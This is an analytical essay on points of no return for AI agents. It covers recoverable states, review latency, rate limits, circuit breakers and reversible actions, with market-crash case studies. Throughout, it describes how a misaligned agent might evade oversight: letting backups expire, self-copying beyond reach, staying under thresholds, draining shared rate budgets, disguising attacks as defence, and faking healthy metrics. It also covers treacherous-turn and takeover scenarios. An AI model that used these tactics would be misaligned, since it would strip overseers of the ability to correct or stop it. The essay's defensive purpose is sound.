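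Mathematicians call $R$, the set of recoverable states, the viability kernel of $K$. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) applies this concept to AI agents. The point of no return is the moment $t^*$ at which the system leaves $R$. The loss occurs when the system leaves $K$, which can't happen before $t^*$ because every recoverable state is in $K$. A recoverable state may still be hazardous, as long as someone can end the hazard before it causes a loss.

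The time between the point of no return and the harm can be very short. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) gives the example of a robotic vehicle two metres from a wall and moving at 100 km/h. No steering or braking can prevent the crash, which follows in less than a tenth of a second.

With data, weeks can pass between the point of no return and the first visible harm. Suppose a database agent has made a faulty copy of the customer records and nobody has noticed. On Monday it deletes the old records, which the company can still restore from a backup. On Friday a routine clean-up erases the backup. This is the point of no return, although customers see no change. A month later, a customer complains about a missing order.

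An analyst can find $R$ by working backwards. The analyst starts with all the states in $K$ and removes those from which every action leads immediately to a loss. The next step is to remove the states from which every action leads to a loss or to a state already removed, and the analyst repeats this step until no more states can be removed. If the last good copy will be erased in an hour and restoring from it takes two hours, that state is also removed, even though the copy still exists.

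The definition assumes that one controller chooses all the actions. When the agent is misaligned, its overseers choose only some of them, so a state is safely recoverable only if they can prevent a loss whatever the agent does. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) relates the viability kernel to the "winning region" of a game between a controller and an opponent, and calls the states outside it the "losing set". Suppose an agent can erase the old records, the new copy and the backup within a few seconds. The company can still recover from most mistakes if the agent cooperates, but it may already be unable to prevent a loss if the agent is hostile, even though its databases look the same in both cases.

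Whether a system can recover from a state also depends on which interventions are available. *Control Laws in Aging and Longevity* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to drug discovery, points out that the viability kernel grows as interventions are added and shrinks as they are removed. An agent could therefore take a company past the point of no return by, for example, disabling the tool that restores backups, even if it left all customer records untouched.

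An agent may have a sound saved state but no permitted way to continue from it. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a recovery point, such as a saved state, from a recovery route, which is what to do next. Some routes continue the task, such as retrying a step or rolling back and making a new plan, while others halt it or hand it to a person.

### How delay brings the point forward

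A car moving at speed $v$ that brakes with deceleration $a$, after a delay of $L$, needs a distance of

$$d = vL + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A driver travelling at 30 m/s who reacts instantly and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 75 metres to stop. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels another 45 metres before braking, and so needs 120. If an obstacle appears 100 metres ahead, the driver who reacts instantly stops with 25 metres to spare. The slower driver has only 55 metres left when the brakes come on, and hits the obstacle at about 15 m/s (56 km/h). The slower driver passed the point of no return 20 metres before the obstacle came into view.

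The same applies to overseers. A slow overseer loses the power to prevent harm sooner than a fast one does. With the database that keeps a deleted table for an hour, an overseer who needs 5 minutes to respond can start as late as 55 minutes after the deletion. One who needs 45 minutes has to start within 15. One who needs 90 minutes would have to start half an hour before the agent deletes the table, so only a check before the deletion can help.

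*Strategies Resilient to Delay* (Fränzle, Winter and Zimmermann, 2023) studies games in which a controller sees the state of play several moves late. A controller that can guarantee a win with a given delay can also guarantee one with any shorter delay. More delay can therefore shrink the set of recoverable states, meaning those from which the controller can still guarantee a win, but can never enlarge it.

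Delay doesn't always shrink the set, though. In one of their examples, the controller works from information two moves old and still avoids the bad state every time, because the old information always leaves one safe action. Overseers who can safely pause the agent at any moment have a similar advantage, since they don't need to know exactly what it is doing, but the pause still has to take effect in time.

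### How each fault crosses the boundary

All the timing and duration faults can take a system out of its recoverable states, but they do so in different ways.

| Fault | How it crosses the boundary | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | An action closes off the alternatives before the deciding information arrives | The agent deletes the old records and the only backup, and then learns that the new copy is faulty |
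| Too late | The protective step comes after the boundary | An engineer revokes the agent's access after it has emailed the records to a stranger |
| Wrong order | The agent destroys the means of recovery before a step that turns out to need it | The agent erases the backup and then corrupts the records during an edit |
| Too long | The system drifts across | The agent keeps making small wrong edits until the last clean backup expires |
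| Too soon | The action stops halfway, and nobody can finish or undo it | Someone kills the agent after it has deleted the old addresses, while the new ones exist only in its memory |

In the drift example, suppose the company keeps each backup for 30 days and the wrong edits begin just after a backup. That backup is the last one without wrong edits, and it expires 30 days later. The edit the agent makes on that day may be no worse than the others. Stopping the agent on day 20 doesn't by itself prevent the loss, because the backup still expires on day 30 unless someone restores or saves it. A company that discovers such a fault therefore has to preserve what it needs for recovery as well as stop the agent.

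An honest agent passes a point of no return by accident, often with a step that causes visible damage and prompts a quick response. A misaligned agent can choose a less visible step. It could let backups expire, become the only user of a restore tool, or persuade staff to retire the old system before doing any obvious harm. In Bostrom's treacherous turn, the AI similarly waits until people can no longer intervene before it turns against them.

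### Copies, shutdown and dependence

A misaligned agent might try to copy itself to computers outside its developer's reach. If it succeeded, ending the developer's own runs would no longer stop it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, responders could still act against the agents by stopping runs inside OpenAI, which they couldn't have done to an independent copy on someone else's servers.

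The first such copy might not be a point of no return, because hosting companies and governments could find it and shut it down. Finding every copy becomes harder as the number grows. If they have a 95% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, their chance of finding them all is about 60% for 10 copies but only 0.6% for 100, and any copy they miss could make more. However, the copies may all rely on the same cloud company or payment account, in which case one action could stop them all.

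An agent that stays on the developer's computers can also become very hard to remove. H-8, the last of the eight hazards that Carlucci and colleagues list for their coding agent, is that the deployment creates dependencies that prevent safe rollback or shutdown. They attach three constraints to it:

- The deployment must never create such dependencies while the system is operating.
- If it does, the system must detect this and restore the ability to roll back and shut down before the agent takes any more safety-relevant actions.
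- If losses have occurred, the company must stop or isolate the agent by other means, such as cutting off its network or credentials, and redesign the deployment before using it again.

The word "safe" is important in H-8 because operators may still be able to stop an agent but cause harm by doing so. Suppose the coding agent has rewritten a hospital's scheduling software and now repairs it every night, and no employee understands the new version. The hospital can still switch the agent off, but the schedule might fail the next morning. Keeping the agent and removing it are then both hazardous, as stopping and flying both were for the crew in Ypsilanti. Marín and Chaudhary's governance software would still have a permitted action in such a case, because their framework always includes a stop command as a last resort.

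The second constraint assumes that the system is still recoverable, meaning that someone can restore the ability to shut down. The hospital could meet this constraint by having staff learn the software while the agent is paused, but only if they finish before the schedule fails. A company therefore needs to test rollback and shutdown regularly while the agent is behaving well, so that it finds out before an emergency if the old version of the software no longer runs.

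Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control as a situation where people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. The International AI Safety Report, which Barrett and colleagues quote, uses a stricter definition, in which AI systems are outside anyone's control and there is "no clear path to regaining control". A company losing control of its codebase for an afternoon might meet the first definition but not the second.

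### Losing control before any takeover

For society, the point of no return might come long before AI systems hold any obvious power. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that people who want to reduce the risk from AI should plan around the day they can no longer reduce it significantly, instead of the day an AI takes over. In one example, a developer has a superhuman AI that is still contained, but nobody knows how to align it. Rivals will soon build their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. At that point nobody can stop the takeover, even though it might still take years.

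Kokotajlo's other examples don't require such a powerful system. Weaker AIs could become so profitable that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing their development or keeping them out of positions of power. AI persuasion tools could make politics so tribal that governments and developers never take the risk seriously. In both cases, society would lose the time or political support it needs to act, even though people would still formally hold all the power.

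If a takeover would come in 15 years but the chance to prevent it ends in eight, a safety project that takes ten years to produce results is too late. It is hard to dispute that the last chance to prevent an event comes no later than the event. The claim that it could come years earlier is more controversial. Kokotajlo's examples show how that could happen, but they assume that persuasion or political action would fail, and either might succeed.

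*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. On the decisive view, an abrupt, large-scale event causes it, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control. On the accumulative view, smaller disruptions such as disinformation, cyberattacks and lost trust in institutions gradually weaken society until a modest further shock sets off a collapse.

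The shock needn't be the real point of no return on the accumulative view. Suppose a weakened society could rebuild its resilience in 20 years, but shocks large enough to bring it down arrive at random, once a decade on average. The chance that one comes before the rebuilding is finished is

$$1 - e^{-20/10} \approx 86\%$$

If rebuilding took two years, the chance would be 18%. Society may have had little chance of recovery for years before the shock arrives.

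Kokotajlo and Kasirzadeh both quote the philosopher Toby Ord, apparently for opposite purposes. Kasirzadeh takes Ord as a representative of the decisive view because Ord describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Kokotajlo quotes Ord's advice to focus on when people can still act, since the effects may come much later. The two ideas are compatible if a decisive moment can pass unnoticed, as when the company's last backup expires.

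Gradual disempowerment can happen without a takeover or a collapse. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that ordinary incentives could slowly erode people's influence over the main systems of society, without hostile AI or a sudden leap in its abilities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one such path, in which AI displaces human workers, who lose their autonomy and eventually can't afford basic necessities. No single agent causes this, so stopping one agent wouldn't prevent it, but a misaligned agent could contribute by making itself difficult to replace.

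*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost meaningful influence over the future and have no realistic way to restore it. That could happen even in a prosperous society. Delegating work to AI doesn't by itself put society past this point of no return, because people may keep the right to overrule the AI's decisions, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The paper therefore calls for separate evidence that authority passes to AI, that human agency erodes, and that the means of restoring it disappear.

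*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stalled or governments slowed it, people would have more time to rebuild skills and institutions before they lost the ability to do so.

### How sharp the boundary is

Some technical boundaries are sharp. If a database erases a deleted table after 60 minutes and no other copy exists, the table can't be recovered after that. But even a well-defined game can have states between guaranteed safety and certain loss. Fränzle and colleagues show that with delayed information, sometimes neither the controller nor its opponent has a strategy that is sure to win. Overseers in such a state can't guarantee safety, but they may still succeed.

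When recovery depends heavily on chance, an analyst has to decide how likely it must be for a state to count as recoverable. A 99% standard puts the point of no return much earlier than a 10% standard. Neither is the natural choice, although the worst-case reasoning in STPA favours the stricter one.

Social points of no return are even vaguer. One objection to Kokotajlo's idea is that a point of no return exists only relative to a set of interventions. A law that parliament could pass in a week might still work long after it was too late to start a ten-year education campaign. Influence can also fade gradually. Suppose people lose a fifth of their remaining influence over AI each year. Their influence falls below half of today's level after about three years and below a tenth after about ten, so the date of the point of no return depends on which threshold the analyst picks.

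Kokotajlo partly anticipates this objection by defining the point of no return relative to a particular group, and by accepting that the group's influence may fade over several years or have begun to fade already. The objection is strong against forecasts that give one exact date but weak against the advice to act early, because acting early is better whenever influence is falling, even without a sharp boundary.

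### Whether anyone can see it coming

Pilots know V1, the takeoff decision speed, before they start to roll because manufacturers have established it for different weights, temperatures and airfields. Most other points of no return are harder to locate. LaValle writes that there is no practical way to determine accurately whether a robot's state makes a collision inevitable, and that the problem gets worse with more momentum and clutter. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) states that common methods, which divide the possible states into a grid, may classify unsafe states as safe. Its own method is designed to err toward classifying safe states as unsafe.

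Erring on the side of caution is sensible for agents too. A company that doesn't know exactly when recovery becomes impossible can still set a limit well before then. For example, it could require a person to approve any deletion that would leave only one good copy, without working out every way that copy might be lost. But people will then sometimes have to approve harmless deletions.

Marín and Chaudhary try to predict when an agent will cross the boundary by tracking trends in its behaviour. Their software combines several measures into an index between −1 and +1 and extends its recent trend in a straight line. If the boundary is at zero and the index is at 0.6 and falling by 0.02 with each operation, the predicted crossing is 30 operations away. They cite simulations in which agents' performance began to decline after a median of 73 interactions, so a warning 30 operations ahead could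 be useful. They have not yet tested how well the index predicts failures.

This approach works much better for drift than for a sudden act. An agent's record can look healthy until it deletes the only copy of a database, and a deceptive agent can deliberately keep its record looking healthy. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that some forms of deception may need measures that their index does not include.

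If an AI is deceptive, people might not be able to tell whether they have passed the point of no return, even if they know everything about the world outside the AI. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has or could get enough access, resources and ability to cause a loss of control if it is misaligned or malfunctions. The *Playbook* predicts that economic and strategic pressure will bring society to this state. People may then still be able to change course if the AI is aligned and works properly, but they may already be past the point of no return if it isn't. To tell which, they would need to know the AI's aims, and according to the *Playbook*, it is hard or impossible to determine in advance whether deploying such a system would lead to an immediate loss of control.

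Overseers should therefore protect their means of recovery before they have evidence that an agent is misaligned. By the time the agent's behaviour provides that evidence, they may no longer be able to act on it.

### Impossible or too expensive

People call an action "irreversible" when nobody can undo it, but also when undoing it would cost more than anyone is willing to pay. If an agent erases the only copy of 100,000 customer records, the company can't restore them, but it might be able to collect the information again. At $20 per customer, that would cost $2 million. A large bank could probably absorb that cost, but it would put a small shop out of business.

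For most of the points of no return in debates about AI and society, going back would be physically possible but would require great sacrifices. Shutting down AI systems that run much of the economy, for example, might cause so much hardship that no government would do it. Kokotajlo's example of profitable AIs is of this kind, and Sienicki and Sienicki's definition includes such cases because it requires a way back to be realistic. Such definitions may lead people to give up too early. Sacrifices that seem unacceptable today may seem small in a crisis, and governments have accepted enormous ones in wars and pandemics.

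But treating every change that is physically possible to reverse as reversible would be worse, because it would hide a real loss of control. The hospital that can't turn off its scheduling agent without cancelling operations has lost some control over it, even though the off switch works. An analyst can avoid the confusion by recording who could reverse the change, how, and how much expense and disruption they could bear. The set of recoverable states then depends on that limit and grows if the limit rises.

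The cost of replacing an agent often rises with time, as staff forget old skills and other systems come to rely on the agent. Suppose it would cost a company $1 million to replace its agent today, and the cost grows by 5% a month. If the company can spend at most $2 million, it passes its point of no return after about 14 months. A budget of $4 million would extend that to about 28 months. The company could gain nearly as much time on the original budget by halving the cost's growth to 2.5% a month, for example by keeping the old system in working order and having staff use it regularly.

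## Limits on how fast an agent may act

Overseers who don't know exactly where the point of no return lies can still slow the agent's approach to it with a rate limit, which caps how many actions the agent may take, or how much effect it may have, in a given time. The limit gives a stop command time to arrive, and it works even if nobody understands the agent's aims.

### Five ways to slow an agent

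Engineers have long used the token bucket to control traffic on computer networks, and it can limit an agent's actions in the same way. The bucket holds up to $b$ tokens, each action uses one, and the software adds tokens at a steady rate $r$ until the bucket is full. If the bucket is empty, the agent waits. Suppose the bucket holds ten tokens and gains one every three minutes. After half an hour idle, the agent can act ten times in quick succession, and then once every three minutes. The burst lets it finish short jobs at normal speed.

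A compulsory delay holds each action for a fixed time before it takes effect. If outgoing emails wait for 30 minutes, a reviewer who takes 25 minutes to check one can still cancel it. But a delay doesn't limit the number of actions. The agent can queue 900 emails in half an hour, and they will all go out unless someone intervenes. The delay slows the work only slightly when the actions are independent, but a chain of 100 steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before, would take 50 hours.

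A cap limits a total, such as the money an agent spends or the number of agents that run at once. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run computer networks, proposes budgets for tool calls, text processed, time and risk. An agent that uses up a budget has to stop, call in a person or roll back its work.

Software can also pause the agent each time it completes a set number of steps, until a person lets it continue. This requires no clock, and the agent stays paused if the reviewer is asleep.

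A circuit breaker halts activity when it detects a warning sign. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system of rules for economies of AI agents, freezes an agent that makes more than 40 tool calls or sends more than 120 messages on one part of a task. It also freezes an agent whose reasoning departs too far from its recent reasoning. More than three freezes within 20 minutes stop the whole mission. The comparison with recent reasoning should catch sudden changes, but an agent that drifts slowly shifts the baseline and may never trigger a freeze.

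All five devices depend on software that actually stops the agent's actions. Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks in *Stop Means Stop* and found that their pause, cancel and timeout functions don't reliably stop every pending action. For example, one action may wait for approval while another that started alongside it goes ahead. Putting the limit between the agent and the systems it acts on is safer, because every action then has to pass through the limit.

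Permission to run can also expire by default. In *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026), agents hold ten-second leases. In a test, all 16 agents paused within eight seconds, when their leases ran out.

### A safe rate from a bearable loss

A company can work out how fast an agent may act from the loss it can bear. In the worst case, the bucket is full when a fault begins. The agent uses all $b$ tokens at once and then acts at the rate $r$ until the stop takes effect, after the review latency $L$. It therefore completes at most $b + rL$ actions. If each can cost up to $d$ and the company can bear a loss of $D$, then

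$$d\,(b + rL) \le D \qquad\text{so}\qquad r \le \frac{D/d - b}{L}$$

Suppose an action can cost $500, the company can bear a loss of $10,000, review takes 30 minutes, and the limit allows a burst of ten actions. The company can bear 20 actions. The burst uses ten of them, which leaves ten for the half hour, so beyond the burst the agent may act at most once every three minutes. Without a limit, the agent could complete 900 actions in that half hour, which could cost $450,000.

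The safe rate depends heavily on how quickly overseers respond:

| Review latency | Fastest safe rate after a burst of ten |
|---|---|
| 35 seconds (OpenAI's halt time, if detection and decision were instant) | One action every 3.5 seconds |
| 5 minutes | One every 30 seconds |
| 30 minutes | One every 3 minutes |
| 8 hours (nobody on duty overnight) | One every 48 minutes |
| 1 week | One every 17 hours |

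A smaller burst allows a faster steady rate. With a latency of 30 minutes and a burst of one, the agent could act about every 95 seconds. A burst of 20 could by itself cause the maximum tolerable loss, so the safe steady rate would be zero.

For a misaligned agent, $d$ has to be the cost of the worst action, not the average one. If most actions could cost $5 but a few could cost $500, an agent that errs at random will seldom pick the expensive ones, but one that wants to do damage can use every token on them.

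A pause for review after every 20 actions also keeps the loss within $10,000, however long the review takes. If each review takes 30 minutes, the agent completes 20 actions about every 31 minutes, nearly twice the steady rate of the token bucket. But someone has to review the agent's work about 47 times a day, whereas the token bucket requires a person only when something seems wrong.

People can also become careless when they have to review actions frequently. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found that agents were safest when software sent only some of their actions to a person, because routine requests use up the attention that reviewers need for dangerous ones.

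### When no rate is safe

If a single action can do more harm than the company can bear, no rate limit short of a ban makes it safe. Suppose a company can afford to lose $10,000, but one bank transfer can lose it $50,000. Limiting the agent to one transfer a year only postpones the loss. The company has to make the action smaller, for example by capping transfers at $500, or have someone approve it beforehand. Some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a database, have no harmless smaller version, so they need approval.

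The calculation also fails when nobody notices a fault, because the latency then has no upper bound. A cap on total change since the last check, like the one on deleted customer records, still limits the damage.

A third difficulty is that the formula adds up losses, but some errors multiply because later steps build on them. Ten bad entries in a price list could lead other software to send thousands of wrong invoices, even though the agent acted only ten times. The $500 in the example would have to include all the losses that one action causes before someone intervenes.

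### The crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets have used speed limits and trading halts for decades. One of the best-documented cases is the crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from the joint report on the crash by the two US market regulators.

At 2:32 pm Eastern time, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which follow the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The group's program was set to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. By 2:45, as prices fell rapidly, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. By 2:45:28, there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

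An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. According to Duffy's (2010) testimony for CME, the price had just fallen 12.75 points in about half a second. The safeguard triggers when waiting orders would otherwise push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six points either way. During the pause, traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but none could execute. An auction then set a new starting price. Prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33, soon began to recover, and were nearly back to their earlier level by 3:08.

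The selling program's own rate limit was poor because it rose with trading volume. Volume can be high even when there are few willing buyers, since fast traders can pass the same contracts back and forth. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the intermediaries' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, or 8% of the planned sale. A rate limit for agents would have the same flaw if it let them act faster whenever the system was busy. An agent's limit should depend on how much overseers can check and correct.

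The pause covered only one product. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Many came from ordinary investors' orders. An agent could similarly keep doing damage through its other tools if a circuit breaker stopped only one of them.

### Whether circuit breakers help or hasten selling

The timing suggests that the five-second pause helped, but a single crash can't show what prices would have done without it. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee concluded that the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

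A circuit breaker could also make a fall worse. Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts, which pushes the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. China suspended a new market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 after it had closed the stock market early on two of its first four trading days. Prices were already falling for other reasons, so this doesn't prove that the breaker caused the rush to sell.

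The magnet effect seems less likely to have mattered in the final moments before the CME pause, because people can't react to a fall that takes half a second. The evidence on whether halts help is too limited to support a general rule for markets, let alone for AI agents.

An agent that expects to reach a threshold has a similar reason to rush beforehand, or to stay just below it. A token bucket limits such a rush because the agent can take only as many actions as it has tokens left. A breaker that triggers only after the damage starts doesn't limit the actions taken before then, so a company may want both.

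### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because nothing automatically stopped its software from trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed the eighth, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. On 1 August 2012, new orders activated that function. It had once counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, so it now kept sending orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the software that was trading.

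In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short.

People had several chances to stop this. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that showed no limits and raised no alarms. Technicians then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function there too. They would have done better to disconnect the system before looking for the cause.

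The SEC found that Knight had broken rules on short selling and the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to have controls that prevent erroneous orders and orders beyond preset credit or capital limits. Knight settled for a $12 million fine without admitting or denying the findings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

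Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but it hadn't linked the limit to the software that placed the orders. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second. An automatic stop at that point would have prevented almost all the loss.

A cap on the number of orders might have worked less well, because the same software normally handled about 1% of all US share trading and a large number of orders wasn't unusual. The SEC suggested comparing the orders that left the software with those that came in, which would have shown almost at once that something was wrong. For an agent, the equivalent is to compare what it does with what its task requires. This check would flag an agent that made 4 million payments when it had 212 invoices to pay.

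### How far markets resemble agents

Knight's software resembles an AI agent in the ways that matter most for speed. It had wide authority, acted far faster than people could follow and kept going because it lacked a signal to stop. But it repeated one simple mistake, while an agent can vary its actions, and a misaligned one may look for a way around a limit on its speed.

Markets also have advantages that most companies lack. Every E-mini trade went through one exchange, which could stop them all, whereas an agent may act through dozens of separate services. A sharp fall in price is an obvious warning sign, but nothing similar shows that an agent's work is going wrong. The five-second pause in 2010 was long enough because buyers, many of them automated, could return in that time, but it would be too short for people to review what an agent had done.

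The market cases therefore support automatic limits on total effect more strongly than they support short pauses. There is little direct evidence about agents, and most of the work from 2025 and 2026 consists of proposals. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, include rate limiting in a gateway that would check every agent's actions, but they have not yet tested the design. The test with 16 agents shows that software can halt many agents together, but not how much harm a speed limit would prevent in ordinary use or how much useful work would be lost.

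### Lost usefulness and competition

An agent that acts once every three minutes is 90 times slower than one that acts every two seconds, and few companies would pay for it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that oversight is costly and can undermine the value of giving an agent autonomy.

A company can avoid much of this slowdown by limiting the total effect of the agent's actions instead of their speed. Each action then uses tokens in proportion to the harm it could do, so editing a private draft uses none and paying a supplier uses many. Suppose 1% of the agent's actions could each cost $500 and the rest are harmless. At one action every two seconds, the agent takes a $500 risk every 200 seconds on average. The limit allows one every 180 seconds, so the agent would rarely have to wait. Someone still has to classify the actions correctly. Reading a file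 looks harmless, for example, but the file may contain passwords.

Another option is to tighten the limit only when review falls behind. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) advise companies to set a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the work exceeds it, the system should slow the agents, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. Carlucci and colleagues also want the system to slow an agent that outpaces its overseers. The agent in the example could act once every 30 seconds at a latency of five minutes, but only once every 48 minutes at a latency of eight hours.

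Adjusting the rate limit to reviewers' response time makes better use of the agent, but the company has to know in advance how quickly its reviewers can respond. If an unanswered alert is the first sign that they have gone home, the agent may already have spent hours at the daytime rate. A misaligned agent could wait to act until reviewers are away and the limit is still high. The limit should therefore tighten before staff leave, and drop to its slowest setting if the measurement of response time fails.

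Competition makes limits harder to maintain. A company that limits its agents bears the cost every day but benefits only when the limits prevent an accident, so it may loosen them if its rivals have none. A rule that binds every company reduces this pressure. The SEC's market access rule is a useful model because it requires brokers to set and enforce limits but leaves much of the detail to them. However, the rule had applied to Knight Capital for more than a year before its accident, and Knight had never considered in its own reviews what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. A similar rule for agents would need to require outsiders to test the limits.

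The main European law, the AI Act, offers little help for now. Gardhouse and colleagues find its oversight provisions ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. The EU has also postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### When slowing the agent makes it too late

A rate limit delays commands, so it can cause the timing faults it is meant to prevent. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite a security company's report of attackers who used AI to move from one computer to another inside a network in 27 seconds. At that pace, they could move six times while a defending agent waited three minutes for its rate limit to allow another command. If that command was to cut an infected computer off from the network, it would come too late.

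A company can solve this by applying the same calculation separately to defensive actions. If wrongly disconnecting a computer costs at most $50 in lost work and the company can bear a loss of $10,000, it could let the agent disconnect up to 200 computers at once and then make it wait for a person. The cap would limit the damage if an attacker tried to provoke the agent into disconnecting everything.

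The company should keep the list of defensive actions short, because a misaligned agent has a reason to present its attacks as defence. For example, the list should exclude actions against the computers that monitor the agent, or the agent could disconnect them.

A limit can also stop an operation halfway, for example if the agent runs out of tokens between deleting the old addresses and writing the new ones. The software can prevent this by reserving enough tokens for the whole operation before it lets the agent begin.

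### Many agents at once

Limits on individual agents give little protection when many agents share a fault. Suppose 100 agents may each take ten actions at once and then one every three minutes. Each can take 20 actions in half an hour, so together they can take 2,000 and lose $1 million, a hundred times the bearable loss. Agents that run on the same model may well make the same mistake at the same time, and an agent that can start copies of itself can multiply its own allowance.

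Reid and colleagues recommend platform-wide ceilings on the number of helper agents running at once, the rate of calls and the resources they use. A single bucket shared by all the agents achieves something similar. With the original limits, it would keep the total loss within $10,000, but each agent could sustain only one action every five hours. If the company reduced the maximum cost of an action from $500 to $50, each agent could act about every 16 minutes. Making actions smaller is therefore often a better way to run many agents than accepting a larger loss.

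When agents share a bucket, one agent can use up all the tokens and leave none for the others. A misaligned agent could do this just before an attack to hold back the agents that would respond. Defensive agents therefore need an allowance that no other agent can use.

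## Actions that can be undone

A rate limit can't protect a company from an action that would do too much damage even once, such as deleting the only copy of a database. But if the company keeps deleted databases for two days before erasing them, undoing the deletion in that time may take only a few minutes' work. An action is reversible if a stated party can undo its effects, by stated means and within a stated time. A company can safely let an agent work faster when more of the agent's actions are reversible.

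### The value of waiting

Suppose an agent is considering an action that nobody can undo. There is a 60% chance that the action is right and gains the company 10, and a 40% chance that it is wrong and loses 12. Acting now is worth, on average,

$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 12 = 1.2$$

This is more than zero, so the action looks worthwhile. But suppose the agent could wait, at a cost of 1, while someone finds out whether the action is right. It would then act only if it was, and waiting would be worth

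$$0.6 \times 10 - 1 = 5$$

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits favours building on natural areas too often, because a developer who builds on a wilderness gives up the chance to use whatever people later learn about its value. Claude Henry independently published the same basic argument that year. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) makes a similar point about AI agents. An irreversible action permanently reduces the outcomes an agent can reach, and a better plan or a more capable model can't bring them back.

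Waiting helps only if someone learns something in the meantime. If nobody does, the company faces the same gamble after paying 1, and waiting is worth only 0.2. If a check catches a wrong action with probability $q$ and never blocks a right one, waiting is worth $0.2 + 4.8q$. This is better than acting at once only if the check catches more than about 21% of wrong actions. A reviewer who approves nearly everything without reading it would catch too few.

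If the company can undo a wrong action at a cost of 2, acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 2 = 5.2$, slightly more than waiting. The company learns whether the action was right by seeing what happens, and avoids the cost of the delay.

### Degrees of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each.

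| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a database | Act freely |
| R1: restorable | Writing back the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2: compensable | A further action that leads to an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table, which the agent can delete again | Ask, or use a budget that someone has approved |
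| R3: hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab that holds an unsaved draft | Ask each time |
| R4: irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Sending a message to an outsider | Never act without a person |

An action is restorable only if there is a full record of the earlier state, whoever took the action can write that state back without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. An audit log that records every change isn't enough if the agent's user lacks permission to write the old values back.

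Waghmare and Sufi hold that reversible actions can still cause harm. An agent that shuts down a hospital's computers for an hour may leave every file unchanged, but patients could suffer in the meantime.

They drafted labels for 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 in R0. Of the 203 that can change something, they judged 115 (57%) irreversible and 31 (15%) restorable. These shares count each tool once, but agents may use some tools far more often than others.

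The labels are uncertain. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools, rated 148, and agreed with the draft on 75. In 67 of the 73 disagreements, Sufi put the tool in a less reversible class. The sample included all 31 tools labeled restorable in the draft, but Sufi put only two tools in that class. Some of the disagreement was about where an action's effects end, for example whether a change counts as a disclosure if it also sends someone a notification. The review isn't independent evidence, because Sufi is a coauthor and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them.

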